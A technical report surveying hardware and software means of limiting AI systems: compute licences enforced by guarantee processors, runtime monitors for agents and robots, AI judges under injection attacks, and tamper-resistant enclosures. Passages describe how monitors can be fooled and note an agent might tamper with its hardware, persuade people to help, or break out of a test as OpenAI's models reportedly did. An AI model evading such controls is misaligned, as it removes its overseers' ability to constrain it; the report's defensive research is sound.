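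*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes placing a second, much simpler processor beside the AI chip. This guarantee processor checks the chip's work against agreed rules and can sign a certificate of compliance without revealing the work itself. A secure enclosure protects both processors from physical tampering. The AI chip's design is a trade secret, but the guarantee processor's could be public, so a rival company or government could examine it.

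The guarantee processor needs information that the AI chip cannot falsify. Petrie and Aarne prefer to use an interlock on the data path, which all data and instructions must pass through to reach the AI chip. The interlock can record or block this traffic. Its designers don't have to trust the AI chip or know much about how it works.

The traffic between chips matters because thousands of them work together to train a large model, and each one seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Suppose a rule forbids any training run above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One chip holds a result that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to produce, and another holds one that took 5 × 10²⁴, both within the limit. Each result travels with a signed receipt for the computation behind it. When a chip tries to combine the two results, its guarantee processor adds up the receipts, finds a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ and blocks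 the operation. If both results built on the same earlier result, which took 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the processor must count those operations only once. The total is then 9 × 10²⁴, and the processor allows the operation.

An interlock also has to encrypt data leaving the enclosure, or someone could read or change it on the way. How much computation this takes depends on where the interlock sits, because chips exchange far more data with their own memory than with the outside world. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations for each byte and compare the total with the roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations an H100 can perform each second.

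| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between chip and memory | 3,000 GB | about 11% |
| Between neighbouring chips | 900 GB | about 3% |
| Between chip and wider network | 128 GB | about 0.5% |

They also guess that AI developers would tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation requires it, and 20 percent if there is "high-level buy-in". If using a given share of computing power raises costs by a similar share, only the interlock at the network's edge would be cheap enough for companies to adopt without a legal requirement. Dedicated encryption circuits could lower the other figures.

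There are four ways to get such a system into a data centre. The quickest is to run software in a trusted execution environment on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips. This can provide evidence of what a developer ran, but it cannot enforce a rule because the developer can still run something else. A firmware update can enforce a rule, as offline licensing does, but it requires help from the chip's manufacturer and relies on the chip's existing protection.

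New hardware gives stronger guarantees. An outside company could retrofit a guarantee processor by replacing the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses network cards as a security boundary in its own servers. Integrating the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board is the strongest option, because a retrofitted part is easier to separate from the chip, but it also takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins.

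The report, published in April 2025, set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build in the second half of the decade. Even a manufacturer that began work that month would not have finished before the end of 2028. The network card was the only hardware option with much chance of meeting the 2027 goal.

### What engineers have built so far

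Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures a chip's power consumption. Power readings are hard to falsify and help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but a device that takes them falls far short of an interlock. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to develop the guarantee processor, enclosure and interlock into a mature prototype. Industry would then handle production.

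A year after the flexHEG reports, there was still little to test. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness. He categorised on-chip metering, including the embedded blocks and the guarantee processor, as "requires R&D", citing earlier researchers who had found no functional prototypes. He also considered the performance cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor an open question. The encryption estimates cover part of that cost, but not the delay that an interlock might add.

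Ansari compares these designs with a cheaper one that would adapt the performance counters already inside AI chips. Engineers built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so a determined owner could easily defeat them. He suggests using the counters where data-centre companies cooperate, and developing guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance.

Some components have improved. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia had not published details of any encryption for the fast links between its chips. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts these links across 72 chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identified individual AI chips by small physical differences instead of stored keys, with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. This could help an inspector confirm which chip she is communicating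 with, but it does not limit what the chip does.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the hardest requirement, a chip that rival governments both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records fingerprints of everything entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The device is still a concept, but its parts are already on the market. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes a similar approach, using network taps to capture evidence and guards to ensure the taps are wired correctly. These systems could be ready sooner than an integrated guarantee processor, but they collect evidence of a violation for inspectors, whereas an interlock would prevent it.

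### A ceiling on every licence

Licensing leaves open how much computing each licence should allow. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the people affected by an AI agent decide that amount, up to a maximum that the hardware enforces. The model is intended for agents that serve a definite community, such as an agent that allocates a city's electricity.

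In each period, supporters and objectors contribute units of a special currency that the agent cannot hold. The model takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares the sum, so many small contributions outweigh a single large one with the same total. If five supporters give 4 units each, their side has a weight of (5 × 2)² = 100. One objector who gives 36 units has a weight of 36, although the supporters gave only 20 units in total. The net support is 100 − 36 = 64.

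The agent may run only if three conditions hold. An outside body must have certified it as safe for the period, total support must reach a minimum, and net support must exceed a set margin. The margin is higher for starting an agent than for continuing one, so that small changes in opinion don't keep switching it on and off. If the agent may run, it receives

β = min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻))

Here S⁺ and S⁻ are the two sides' effective support, ρ is a rule for converting net support into computing, and Γ is the ceiling. Suppose each point of net support converts to ten hours on an AI chip and the ceiling is 500 hours. A net support of 64 would give the agent 640 hours without the ceiling, but it would get 500. With ten supporters instead of five, net support would rise to 364, and the agent would still get 500.

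The signed licence contains the amount β, the model's name and an expiry date. Signing is slow and takes place online, once per period. The chip then counts the agent's use locally and halts the agent when the budget runs out, so enforcement doesn't need a connection. Chandra and colleagues propose that a flexHEG enforce the ceiling Γ, even if the licence allowed more. A popular agent, or one that had manipulated the voters, could not exceed it. They regard manipulation of voters as the main open problem.

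The ceiling applies to each licence, so an agent whose licence is renewed every month can use Γ every month. It also limits only how much an agent computes. Chandra and colleagues accept that hardware can record this amount but not whether the agent did harm, which a court or auditor would have to judge. They exclude weapons because the harm may be irreversible, and personal assistants because only one person is in charge. The model is theoretical, and its ceiling depends on a guarantee processor that engineers have not yet built.

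### What would work in a robot or a personal device

A robot's chip could check a licence, store a public key in mask ROM and run a meter that counts down. The licence is a small file, and none of these functions requires a data centre. The first difficulty is the price of the circuits, because they take up as much space on a small chip as on a large one.

Ten thousand security blocks need 400 million transistors on any chip. They would take up 40 percent of a robot's processor with one billion transistors, compared with 0.5 percent of a much larger chip. A designer could fit a hundred blocks in 0.4 percent of the robot's processor, but would lose most of the redundancy that makes the scheme attractive. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) illustrates the problem of adding security to small chips. Its design for protecting sensor data increased a very small processor's logic by 161 percent, from 1,954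 units to 5,104. Most of the increase came from cryptography, and the circuits that controlled access to the sensor took only 168 units.

Power budgets vary as much as chip sizes do. The largest AI chips in Petrie and Aarne's report give off up to 1,200 watts each, so a guard that used half a percent of that would need 6 watts, which may be more than an entire small robot controller uses.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), from a different line of research, describes the closest thing to a working interlock for such a device. It is a gate built on a 5-watt circuit board that ran a small language model. The board's processor normally starts a calculation by writing a dozen numbers into the registers of an accelerator, a circuit that multiplies matrices. El-Hadedy removed that direct connection. The processor now receives each job as a sealed package from a separate authority and hands it to the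 gate. The gate checks the whole package before passing on any of it, and accepts each package only once.

In tests, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. In a software simulation of gates that checked each number separately rather than the whole job, 8,000 of 11,000 attempts started a job that no authority had approved. The gate took up 7.45 percent of the chip's logic and added about ten microseconds to the start of jobs that typically took 0.7 or 2.1 milliseconds.

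Against hostile software, the gate comes close to meeting Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor. The processor is wired to reach the accelerator only through the gate, software cannot change the gate as long as trusted code controls the chip's configuration, and the gate is small enough that El-Hadedy could prove its release rules for all possible inputs in about 15 seconds. He did not try to protect the gate against physical tampering.

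The gate controls which calculations the robot performs, though, and an approved multiplication can be a step towards a harmless movement or a dangerous one. The gate would be more useful in front of the motor controller. El-Hadedy's gate does not need to interpret the numbers it passes on, so in principle it could also handle motor commands. But if the authority had to seal each movement as it was needed, the robot would again depend on a remote operator. The authority could seal a set of permitted movements in advance, but the gate only accepts packages in order, and nobody can predict the sequence of movements a robot will need on a busy pavement. A checker that enforces a fixed speed limit suits such a robot better, combined with a licence that controls whether it may go out at all.

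A robot with a mobile connection can easily send the nonces for a daily licence. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, wants the hardware to work even without a network, or with data flowing in only one direction. Frequent shutdowns are a bigger obstacle than connectivity. Data-centre chips run for long periods, but a delivery robot may switch off every night, and in both of Petrie's main designs any unused allowance is lost when the power goes off. The robot would need a new licence every morning. If it counted licences with one-way fuses and restarted ten times a day, 2,000 fuses would last 200 days instead of five years.

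A robot or drone also needs a safe way to stop when its allowance reaches zero, whereas a data-centre chip that halts only leaves a calculation unfinished. The licence should therefore control the AI chip that plans the journey but not the simple backup controller that brakes or lands, so that expiry triggers a safe stop as any other fault would. Petrie and colleagues suggest something comparable for AI chips, a "baseline ruleset" of harmless work that a device may do even without a licence.

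Old hardware will stay in use for longer outside data centres than in them. AI companies replace their chips every few years because newer ones are so much faster, yet *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still predicts that older chips will run for years with few or no guarantees. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners don't have that reason to upgrade. A ten-year-old processor can still navigate a room, but it may lack the secure boot that a firmware licence requires.

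A small chip is also easy to replace with an unlicensed one. Petrie and colleagues discuss putting flexHEGs in military drones, and consider it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody swaps the chip during a conflict. They also think that limits on small amounts of computing are largely futile, because anyone who wants that much can find it elsewhere. A robot's owner could send the planning to a rented computer and leave the licensed chip idle. The motor has to be on the robot, which is a good reason to put the limit on the motor.

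## Which kinds of behaviour can each approach limit?

A limit on the motor can keep a delivery robot slow, but it cannot make the robot deliver anything. Software monitors have the same weakness, and better engineering would not remove it, because it arises when a rule requires an action rather than forbidding one. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory for ordinary programs two decades ago, and researchers now apply it to AI agents.

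### What a monitor can enforce by halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered the simplest kind of monitor, which checks each step a program is about to take and halts the program if the step would break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". More exactly, every run that breaks the rule does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. The bad thing need not be dangerous. "Never deliver on a Sunday" is a safety property because one Sunday delivery breaks the rule for good.

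The proof relies on the monitor having no information about the future and on the program being able to stop at any time. The monitor must therefore halt a run as soon as it becomes unacceptable, because the later steps that might correct it may never happen. It must also halt a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never act. A monitor can work this way only if violations of the rule are definite and irreparable.

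A monitor that works by halting the robot cannot enforce the rule "every customer who pays eventually gets her groceries". A robot that has not delivered by noon may still deliver at one o'clock, so the rule is never broken at a definite moment, and halting the robot would only ensure that the groceries never arrive. In Schneider's example, a monitor forbids a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can obey by doing nothing.

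Adding a two-hour deadline makes the rule a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be undone. The monitor still cannot enforce it, since time keeps passing after the robot is halted. Schneider points out that a monitor could enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. Basin et al. (2012) later added this distinction to the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

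Rules about secrets are also difficult for a monitor to enforce. Suppose the robot must not reveal whether a resident is at home. Parking by the gate reveals this only if the robot would have parked elsewhere had the resident's whereabouts been different, and the monitor can observe only the current run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "always park by the gate", but that also forbids some harmless parking.

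The Simplex switches and safety filters described earlier replace a bad command instead of halting the machine. According to Schneider, this does not materially change which rules a monitor can enforce.

### Holding actions back

A monitor could enforce a speed limit by never letting the robot leave the depot, but the robot would then be useless. To exclude such monitors, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker set two conditions in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). Whatever the monitor lets through must obey the rule, and the monitor must not alter the behaviour of a program that already obeys it. They showed that an edit automaton, a monitor that can suppress the program's actions and insert its own, can meet both conditions for some rules that are not safety properties.

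Suppose an accounting agent may change records only if it eventually writes an entry in an audit log. A halting monitor cannot enforce this, because the agent might change a record and then stop. An edit automaton intercepts each change, sends the agent the usual confirmation, and puts the change in a queue. When the agent writes the audit entry, the automaton releases the changes and the entry together. If the agent never writes the entry, none of the changes takes effect. Databases handle transactions similarly.

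This method would also have prevented the file loss in Khan's example, because a monitor could have held both the deletion and the save until the operator decided, then discarded both.

Even an edit automaton cannot enforce every rule. One example is "Close every file that you open". An agent may open a second file before it closes the first, a third before it closes the second, and so on without end. The agent obeys the rule, because it eventually closes every file, but at least one file is open at any moment, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the queue.

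A monitor also cannot hold back an action whose result must come from outside. If an agent emails a shop and waits for a reply, the monitor has to send the email to get one. Movements are even harder to hold back, because the robot's cameras would show the planner that it had not moved. A turn that was safe at noon may also be dangerous when the monitor releases it five minutes later.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies AI agents whose actions are irreversible. It proves that a monitor which must decide on each action before it happens can enforce only safety properties, and only those that its rule language can express. The paper's example of a rule that such a monitor cannot enforce is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton, which can delay actions, could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. A monitor that has to decide immediately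 must either risk allowing a payment that nobody confirms or risk blocking one that somebody would have confirmed.

Software agents therefore leave more room for this method than robots do, because much of their work happens in files that a monitor can copy. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs a coding agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose only route to the outside is through the monitor. The monitor applies doubtful file changes to a temporary copy. It also holds doubtful requests and sends the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue working. This helps when an action's purpose becomes clear only later. For example, installing a script is routine in programming, and a harmful script may look ordinary until it runs. If the agent needs a real answer, as when it fetches a web page, the monitor has to decide immediately whether to allow the request.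 The checking adds about two milliseconds to each operation.

### Why no procedure can certify every robot

An owner has no general method for checking, before a robot leaves the factory, whether its program will always obey the rules. Rice's theorem, a basic result about computation, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

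Rice's theorem does not cover robots directly, because a robot's program runs in an endless cycle and must choose an action each time round. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) proved two results that do apply to robots. For the first, they take a robot that always obeys its rules and change it so that on every cycle it also runs 100 steps of some unrelated program. If that program ever finishes, the robot starts to break the rules. To tell whether the changed robot will always obey, an inspector must find out whether the unrelated program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. The argument assumes the robot has unlimited memory, since the unrelated program may need more and more of it.

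Their other proof applies to robots with limited memory. Suppose a module could always tell whether the instruction one robot is about to send another is ethical. A designer could put the module inside the sending robot, have it assess the robot's next instruction, and program the robot to send an unethical instruction when the module's answer is "ethical" and an ethical one when the answer is "unethical". The module would be wrong in both cases, so no module that fits in the robot can always be right.

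Neither result prevents an engineer from verifying a particular robot. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that robots may run, and Schneider describes one way to do this, called proof-carrying code. The programmer supplies a proof that the program obeys the rule, and the owner's computer checks the proof before running the program. This method suits a short braking routine much better than a planner built on a large neural network.

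A run-time monitor partly avoids the problem because it checks the planner's command and does not have to predict it. The contrary robot gains no advantage, because it must issue its command before the monitor checks it. If the robot commands too high a speed, the monitor lowers it. *VIGIL* (2026) applies the same idea to the tool calls of AI agents. The record of calls so far is finite, so whether it breaks a safety property can be written as a formula for a standard solver to check.

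Checking each action only partly avoids the problem, because a series of permitted steps can add up to a harmful task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that current monitors give guarantees for one step or a few, and that no system reliably extends them to whole tasks at scale. The original problem also returns when an action is itself a program, such as a script the agent has just written. The monitor cannot always work out beforehand what the script will do, so it has to check the script's actions as they happen. Hempel and colleagues can do this because everything that leaves the virtual machine passes through their monitor, whether it comes from the agent or from a script.

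Even the rules can be impossible to analyse. Ray considered a rule language with two counters that can go up or down and that a rule can test for zero. No program can always tell whether a rule in this language would ever block anything. This becomes possible if counters can only go up and rules only compare each one with a fixed number. Such rules can still express a daily spending cap or "send nothing after the user withdraws permission".

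### Four rules for one robot

Suppose the delivery robot's planner is a language model that also talks to customers, and the owner wants it to follow four rules.

| Rule | What must be measured | Can hardware measure it? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed 1.5 m/s | Wheel rotation and wheel size | Yes, and gears can limit it without measuring | The robot slides downhill, or has larger wheels than the designer assumed |
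| Use no more than a fixed amount of computation | Operations or clock cycles | Yes, on the robot's own chip | The robot uses another computer, or does harm with very little computation |
| Never enter this area | Position, compared with a boundary on a map | Partly, because it needs outside signals and a current map | The position is wrong or missing, or the map is old |
| Never deceive | What the robot said, what it had reason to believe and what the listener will conclude | No | The judge passes a misleading statement or blocks an honest one |

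All four rules are safety properties. A robot that has lied cannot undo the lie by telling the truth later, so Schneider's result does not rule out enforcing the fourth rule. The difficulty is recognising a lie. Ray makes the same distinction between a cap on payments, which a program can check exactly, and a ban on emailing personal data, which needs a judge that may be wrong about what counts as personal.

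Even a speed sensor measures how fast the wheels turn, while the owner cares about how fast the robot moves. A wheel 20 cm in diameter moves the robot at 1.5 m/s when it turns about 2.4 times a second. If a workshop fits 25 cm wheels, the same rotation moves the robot at nearly 1.9 m/s, but the sensor's reading does not change.

Hardware can count computation exactly, as in the licensing schemes, but the count is a less direct measure of any behaviour the owner wants to prevent. A computing budget that allows an hour of navigation also allows a fraudulent message, which takes seconds to write.

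For the area rule, suppose the robot's estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 5 m. To be certain of keeping the robot out of a playground, the monitor has to stop it 5 m from the boundary, which closes a 3 m wide pavement alongside. A smaller margin would keep the pavement open but occasionally let the robot into the playground. The owner may also have wanted to keep the robot away from children at play, and the area rule does not cover those playing in the street.

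The fourth rule has no obvious quantity to measure. Suppose the robot's refrigerator failed for two hours and then restarted, and a customer asks whether her milk has stayed cold. If the robot answers "The refrigerator is working", that is true but misleading. To recognise this, a judge needs the temperature log, the customer's question and some idea of what she will conclude from the answer.

Owners can often replace a vague rule with one that a program can check. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 requirements for agents that serve customers, assist drivers or handle medical records. They judged that fixed code could enforce 93 of them, or 74 percent. Most of those needed only a simple check, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The other 33 involved things like tone, invented information and words that take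 common sense to interpret.

One of those requirements forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". An engineer can verify that check completely, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

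The 74 percent figure applies to agents with narrow jobs and written rules. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 gave the agent no rules. A language model wrote the medical requirements. Hong and colleagues' checks can also query a booking database. A circuit that receives only voltages and counts has no such access and could enforce far fewer of the requirements.

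### What it costs to judge meaning

Designers therefore face a trade-off between how thoroughly they can verify a limit and which kinds of behaviour it can cover. An engineer can verify a gear ratio or a counter, but such parts limit only quantities. A monitor that is itself an AI model can judge whether a message misleads, but nobody can test it completely, so it fails Anderson's size condition. It also has to read conversations and files that the agent has influenced. Forethought's nightwatchman is an intelligent monitor too, so it would have the same problem.

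Ray measured how much useful work such judges block. He tested 23 AI judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were violations, and set each judge's threshold so that it should miss no more than a chosen share of violations. For a target of 5 percent, every judge had to block every instruction, partly because 35 examples are too few to justify a looser threshold. For a target of 10 percent, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1 percent of the violations and blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions.

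He also had judges screen a working agent's calls in 949 simulated tasks in which an attacker tried to misdirect it. The stricter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. A more lenient judge blocked 12 percent of calls and let 30 attacks succeed. These judges were small models, and better ones would make fewer mistakes, but any judge with incomplete information still has to trade missed violations against false alarms.

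Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. In a separate comparison of 389 cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter judge, and five succeeded only with it. A developer therefore cannot predict a monitor's effect just by testing it on recordings of an unmonitored agent.

Ray also found that a small change to the text the judges were given raised the share of violations they missed by 20 to 60 percentage points in 8 of 11 models, even though the violations had not changed.

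Claude Code and Codex CLI already rely on AI monitors of this kind. Li and colleagues made the monitors' replies fail in five ways, and both products blocked the action every time, which is the right default. However, both monitors read text that the agent controls, and the one in Codex CLI also reads the agent's own justification for the action. Li and colleagues did not test whether this text could lead a monitor to approve something harmful.

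### Fixed limits around a fallible judge

The best way to handle the trade-off is to have hardware enforce crude outer bounds while a model or a person exercises judgement inside them. Bad judgement by the model or person then cannot loosen a speed limit that a separate circuit enforces. Schneider's theory supports this arrangement, because when several monitors can each halt the same program, together they enforce all their rules.

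Hempel and colleagues built a software version. An operator writes a fixed policy that can refuse some actions. It allows others if their important details, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a trusted source and the action sends no sensitive data to the wrong place. A judge, which can be a language model or a person, decides only the remaining cases and cannot overturn a refusal. An attacker who fools the judge can therefore get approval only for actions that the policy left to the judge.

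On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated attacks, this arrangement cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85.1 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7 percent without protection. When Hempel and colleagues removed the judge and refused every doubtful action, security stayed about the same but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of its tasks. Their judge was a stronger model than the ones Ray put in front of his agent, and its task was easier because the fixed policy settled most actions first. Against an attacker who kept adapting to the defence, attacks succeeded 8.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent without protection.

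These tests included no rules that refuse an action outright. Hempel and colleagues left such rules out because they would have built the researchers' knowledge of the attacks into the policy. The results are good evidence for dividing the work between fixed rules and a judge, but they do not measure what a hard outer bound adds.

A hardware speed limit can reduce how hard a robot hits someone. A 40 kg robot has 45 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s and 180 at 3 m/s. If the hardware holds the robot to the lower speed on level ground, it can hit someone with only a quarter of the energy when its planner misjudges a crowd. That could still knock over a small child, so the planner or an operator has to decide whether the robot should drive through the crowd.

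Outer bounds help least against deception, because lying takes no more speed, electricity or computation than telling the truth. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm that an agent does through its answers alone. Only the judge can stop a lie, though an owner can limit its effects, for instance by capping the refunds the robot may grant at £50 a day.

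## What would make the hardware resist tampering?

A hardware speed limit protects pedestrians from bad planning software, but not from someone who opens the robot and fits a faster motor. How much protection the hardware needs depends on who might tamper with it, what they want, and how long they can spend alone with the robot.

### Who might interfere

A thief who steals the delivery robot has little money to spend on it, but he can keep it in a garage for months. He also doesn't care if somebody later notices that he opened it.

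The owner has the same access and more to lose. A delivery company that tampered with its robots to make them faster could lose its permit if an inspector found out. Petrie and Aarne, who describe likely attackers for AI chips, expect a company in this position to work in secret and involve few employees, because any of them might report it. But larger groups can also keep a secret. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

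A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret effort to tamper with the hardware, or thousands to an open one. If it helps design the hardware, it can also plant a weakness to use later. The manufacturer could do the same with any chip it makes. Petrie designed his embedded off-switch mainly to resist a clandestine project with a billion-dollar budget, and he considers a state harder to defend against.

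Neither of these analyses lists the agent itself, which has the most constant access. Its software already runs on the machine, and a robot with hands may be able to open the hardware with a screwdriver. An agent without hands might persuade or pay a person to help. Unlike a thief, an agent could shut itself down by making a mistake with its own processor. Its most likely route is through software, as when OpenAI's models broke out of a test.

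The attacker's aim matters as much as his resources. An attacker who wants to steal a secret may need to compromise only one device, while one who wants to escape a limit on large-scale AI training has to unlock thousands of chips. According to *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), a standard from NIST, the US government's standards agency, the main goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. The hardware therefore doesn't have to withstand every possible attack.

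### Tamper evidence and tamper response

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert attackers, who must keep looking honest, and overt attackers, who don't need to hide their tampering. The delivery company is a covert attacker, while the thief and a government that has announced it is leaving a treaty are overt ones.

A tamper-evident device is designed to show a trace of interference that an inspector can find. This works against covert attackers, and the inspector doesn't have to examine every device. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and has secretly altered 100. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the company altered only ten, the chance is about 26 percent. Tamper evidence therefore suits rules that matter only when somebody breaks them on a large scale. Inspection also depends on the company producing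 the chips that the inspector picks, and the company might report a few altered ones as lost.

Evidence of tampering is not enough to make a promise about future behaviour credible. Suppose a government agrees that its AI chips will stop in January unless the other parties to a treaty renew their licences. In February it openly breaks the seals and removes the licence check. The broken seals prove what it did, but the chips still work. The promise would have been credible only if opening a chip disabled it before anyone could reach the check. Tamper-responsive devices do this. They detect interference and then disable themselves or erase their keys.

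Likewise, a seal on the delivery robot may deter its owner from tampering, but only a tamper response can stop a thief from using it.

### What the device must protect

The device first needs to protect its keys. A chip uses a private key to sign its attestations, which are statements about what software it is running. Anyone who copied that key could make a different machine pass as the approved one. Each chip should have its own key, so that a stolen key can be used to impersonate only one chip. The blocks in Petrie's main design avoid the problem by storing only the authority's public key, which doesn't need to be secret. That key must still be impossible to change, so he puts it in mask ROM.

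A licence that expires on a given date also requires a clock that the owner cannot set back. Petrie's licences don't need one because they are measured in clock cycles or operations, but a rule such as "no flying after sunset" does. If the clock loses power, the device can't determine how much time has passed, and the cautious response is to treat its licence as expired.

Old software is another risk. Suppose the maker of a speed checker releases a new version to fix a fault. The faulty version still carries the maker's signature, so secure boot alone would accept it. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in protected memory and refusing anything older.

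These measures all depend on nobody being able to reach the circuits, so the device needs a sealed enclosure. One method is to run a fine conducting mesh through the walls and constantly measure its electrical properties, which change if somebody breaks the mesh. Other sensors detect light, radiation, and unusual voltages or temperatures. Petrie and Aarne recommend several sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one part.

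The sensors also need their own power to keep working when somebody unplugs the machine. A battery can supply it until it runs down. A physically unclonable function needs no battery. It derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in a material, here the enclosure, so damage to the enclosure destroys the key. But it may take seconds to respond, while active sensors take milliseconds. Destroying the key also disables the chip only if the chip needs something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware. A single employee who leaked the firmware could undo that protection for every chip.

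A device that protects secret data can respond to tampering by erasing its keys, but one that enforces a commitment about future use has to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest destroying critical circuits with a stored electrical charge, which could be added to existing designs. They also describe one-way fuses spread throughout the chip, which would be highly effective but must be part of the design from the start. A third idea, a reactive material that burns out the circuits, is more experimental.

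Protection against tampering does not help if the chip left the factory with a hidden weakness. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it. Inspectors cannot do this to the chips that people will use, because it destroys them, so they will detect a change made to every chip but may miss one made to only a few. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same checks on all three and following the majority. A single dishonest manufacturer could not then approve a forbidden computation, though it might still disrupt the chip's work. States could even use the guarantee hardware to introduce small errors that slow a rival's research.

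Finally, the device has to fail safely. A robot or drone that detects tampering should disable its planner, as it would when a licence expires, but leave running the backup controller that brakes or lands it. Because that controller still runs after tampering, it has to be too simple to be worth stealing.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

NIST's FIPS 140-3 is the usual standard for protection against tampering. It covers cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and encrypt data. Independent laboratories test the modules, and a joint American and Canadian programme validates them. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) sets out what each of the standard's four levels requires, and the testing laboratory atsec (2019) gives a similar summary.

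| Level | Physical protection required | Effect on someone who interferes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | None |
| 2 | An opaque covering and tamper-evident materials | Leaves a visible trace |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects the opening of covers and doors and resists probing through gaps | Opening a cover erases the keys |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults | Breaking in at any point erases the keys |

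The levels also differ in how a module must handle abnormal conditions, such as extreme heat or the wrong voltage. At Level 3 the maker can either build in protection or show through testing that the module stays secure, while Level 4 requires built-in protection. Some attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use, leave the case intact. The two lower levels require only documentation of the defences against these attacks, while the upper two require tests.

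The levels are meant for different surroundings, which NIST describes as ranging from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location". A delivery robot on a pavement is at the unprotected end, for which few products are certified. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

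NIST warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The standard is also a poor fit for limits on behaviour, because it requires the module to respond to tampering by erasing its secrets. If a robot's speed checker contains only a public key, it has no secrets to erase, so this response doesn't affect the robot. The designer has to make the motor depend on a secret inside the module, so that erasing it stops the robot.

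A Level 4 rating also gives little information about how the module was made. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), the latest edition of the international standard behind FIPS 140-3, adds an annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation, but FIPS 140-3 follows the 2012 edition.

### Cooling, repair and false alarms

Most certified modules are small and run cool, unlike the leading AI chips. An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the enclosure contains the cooler too, air or liquid must pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that gives up its heat at the wall. Engineers would still have to test these proposals on AI chips.

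Repair is harder to reconcile with security, because nobody, not even a technician, should be able to open a sealed enclosure. AI chips fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware problems.

A larger enclosure is easier to build around existing equipment, but more likely to contain something broken. If each chip has a 5 percent chance of needing repair in a year, an enclosure with eight chips has a 34 percent chance of containing at least one failure in that time, and one with 72, the number in a current Nvidia rack, has a 98 percent chance. The owner could install spare chips and leave the failed ones idle. This works where every chip connects to a central switch, as in the Nvidia rack, but less well in Google's grids, where a dead chip disrupts the routes between its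 neighbours. An attacker who defeats a large enclosure also gains access to many chips at once.

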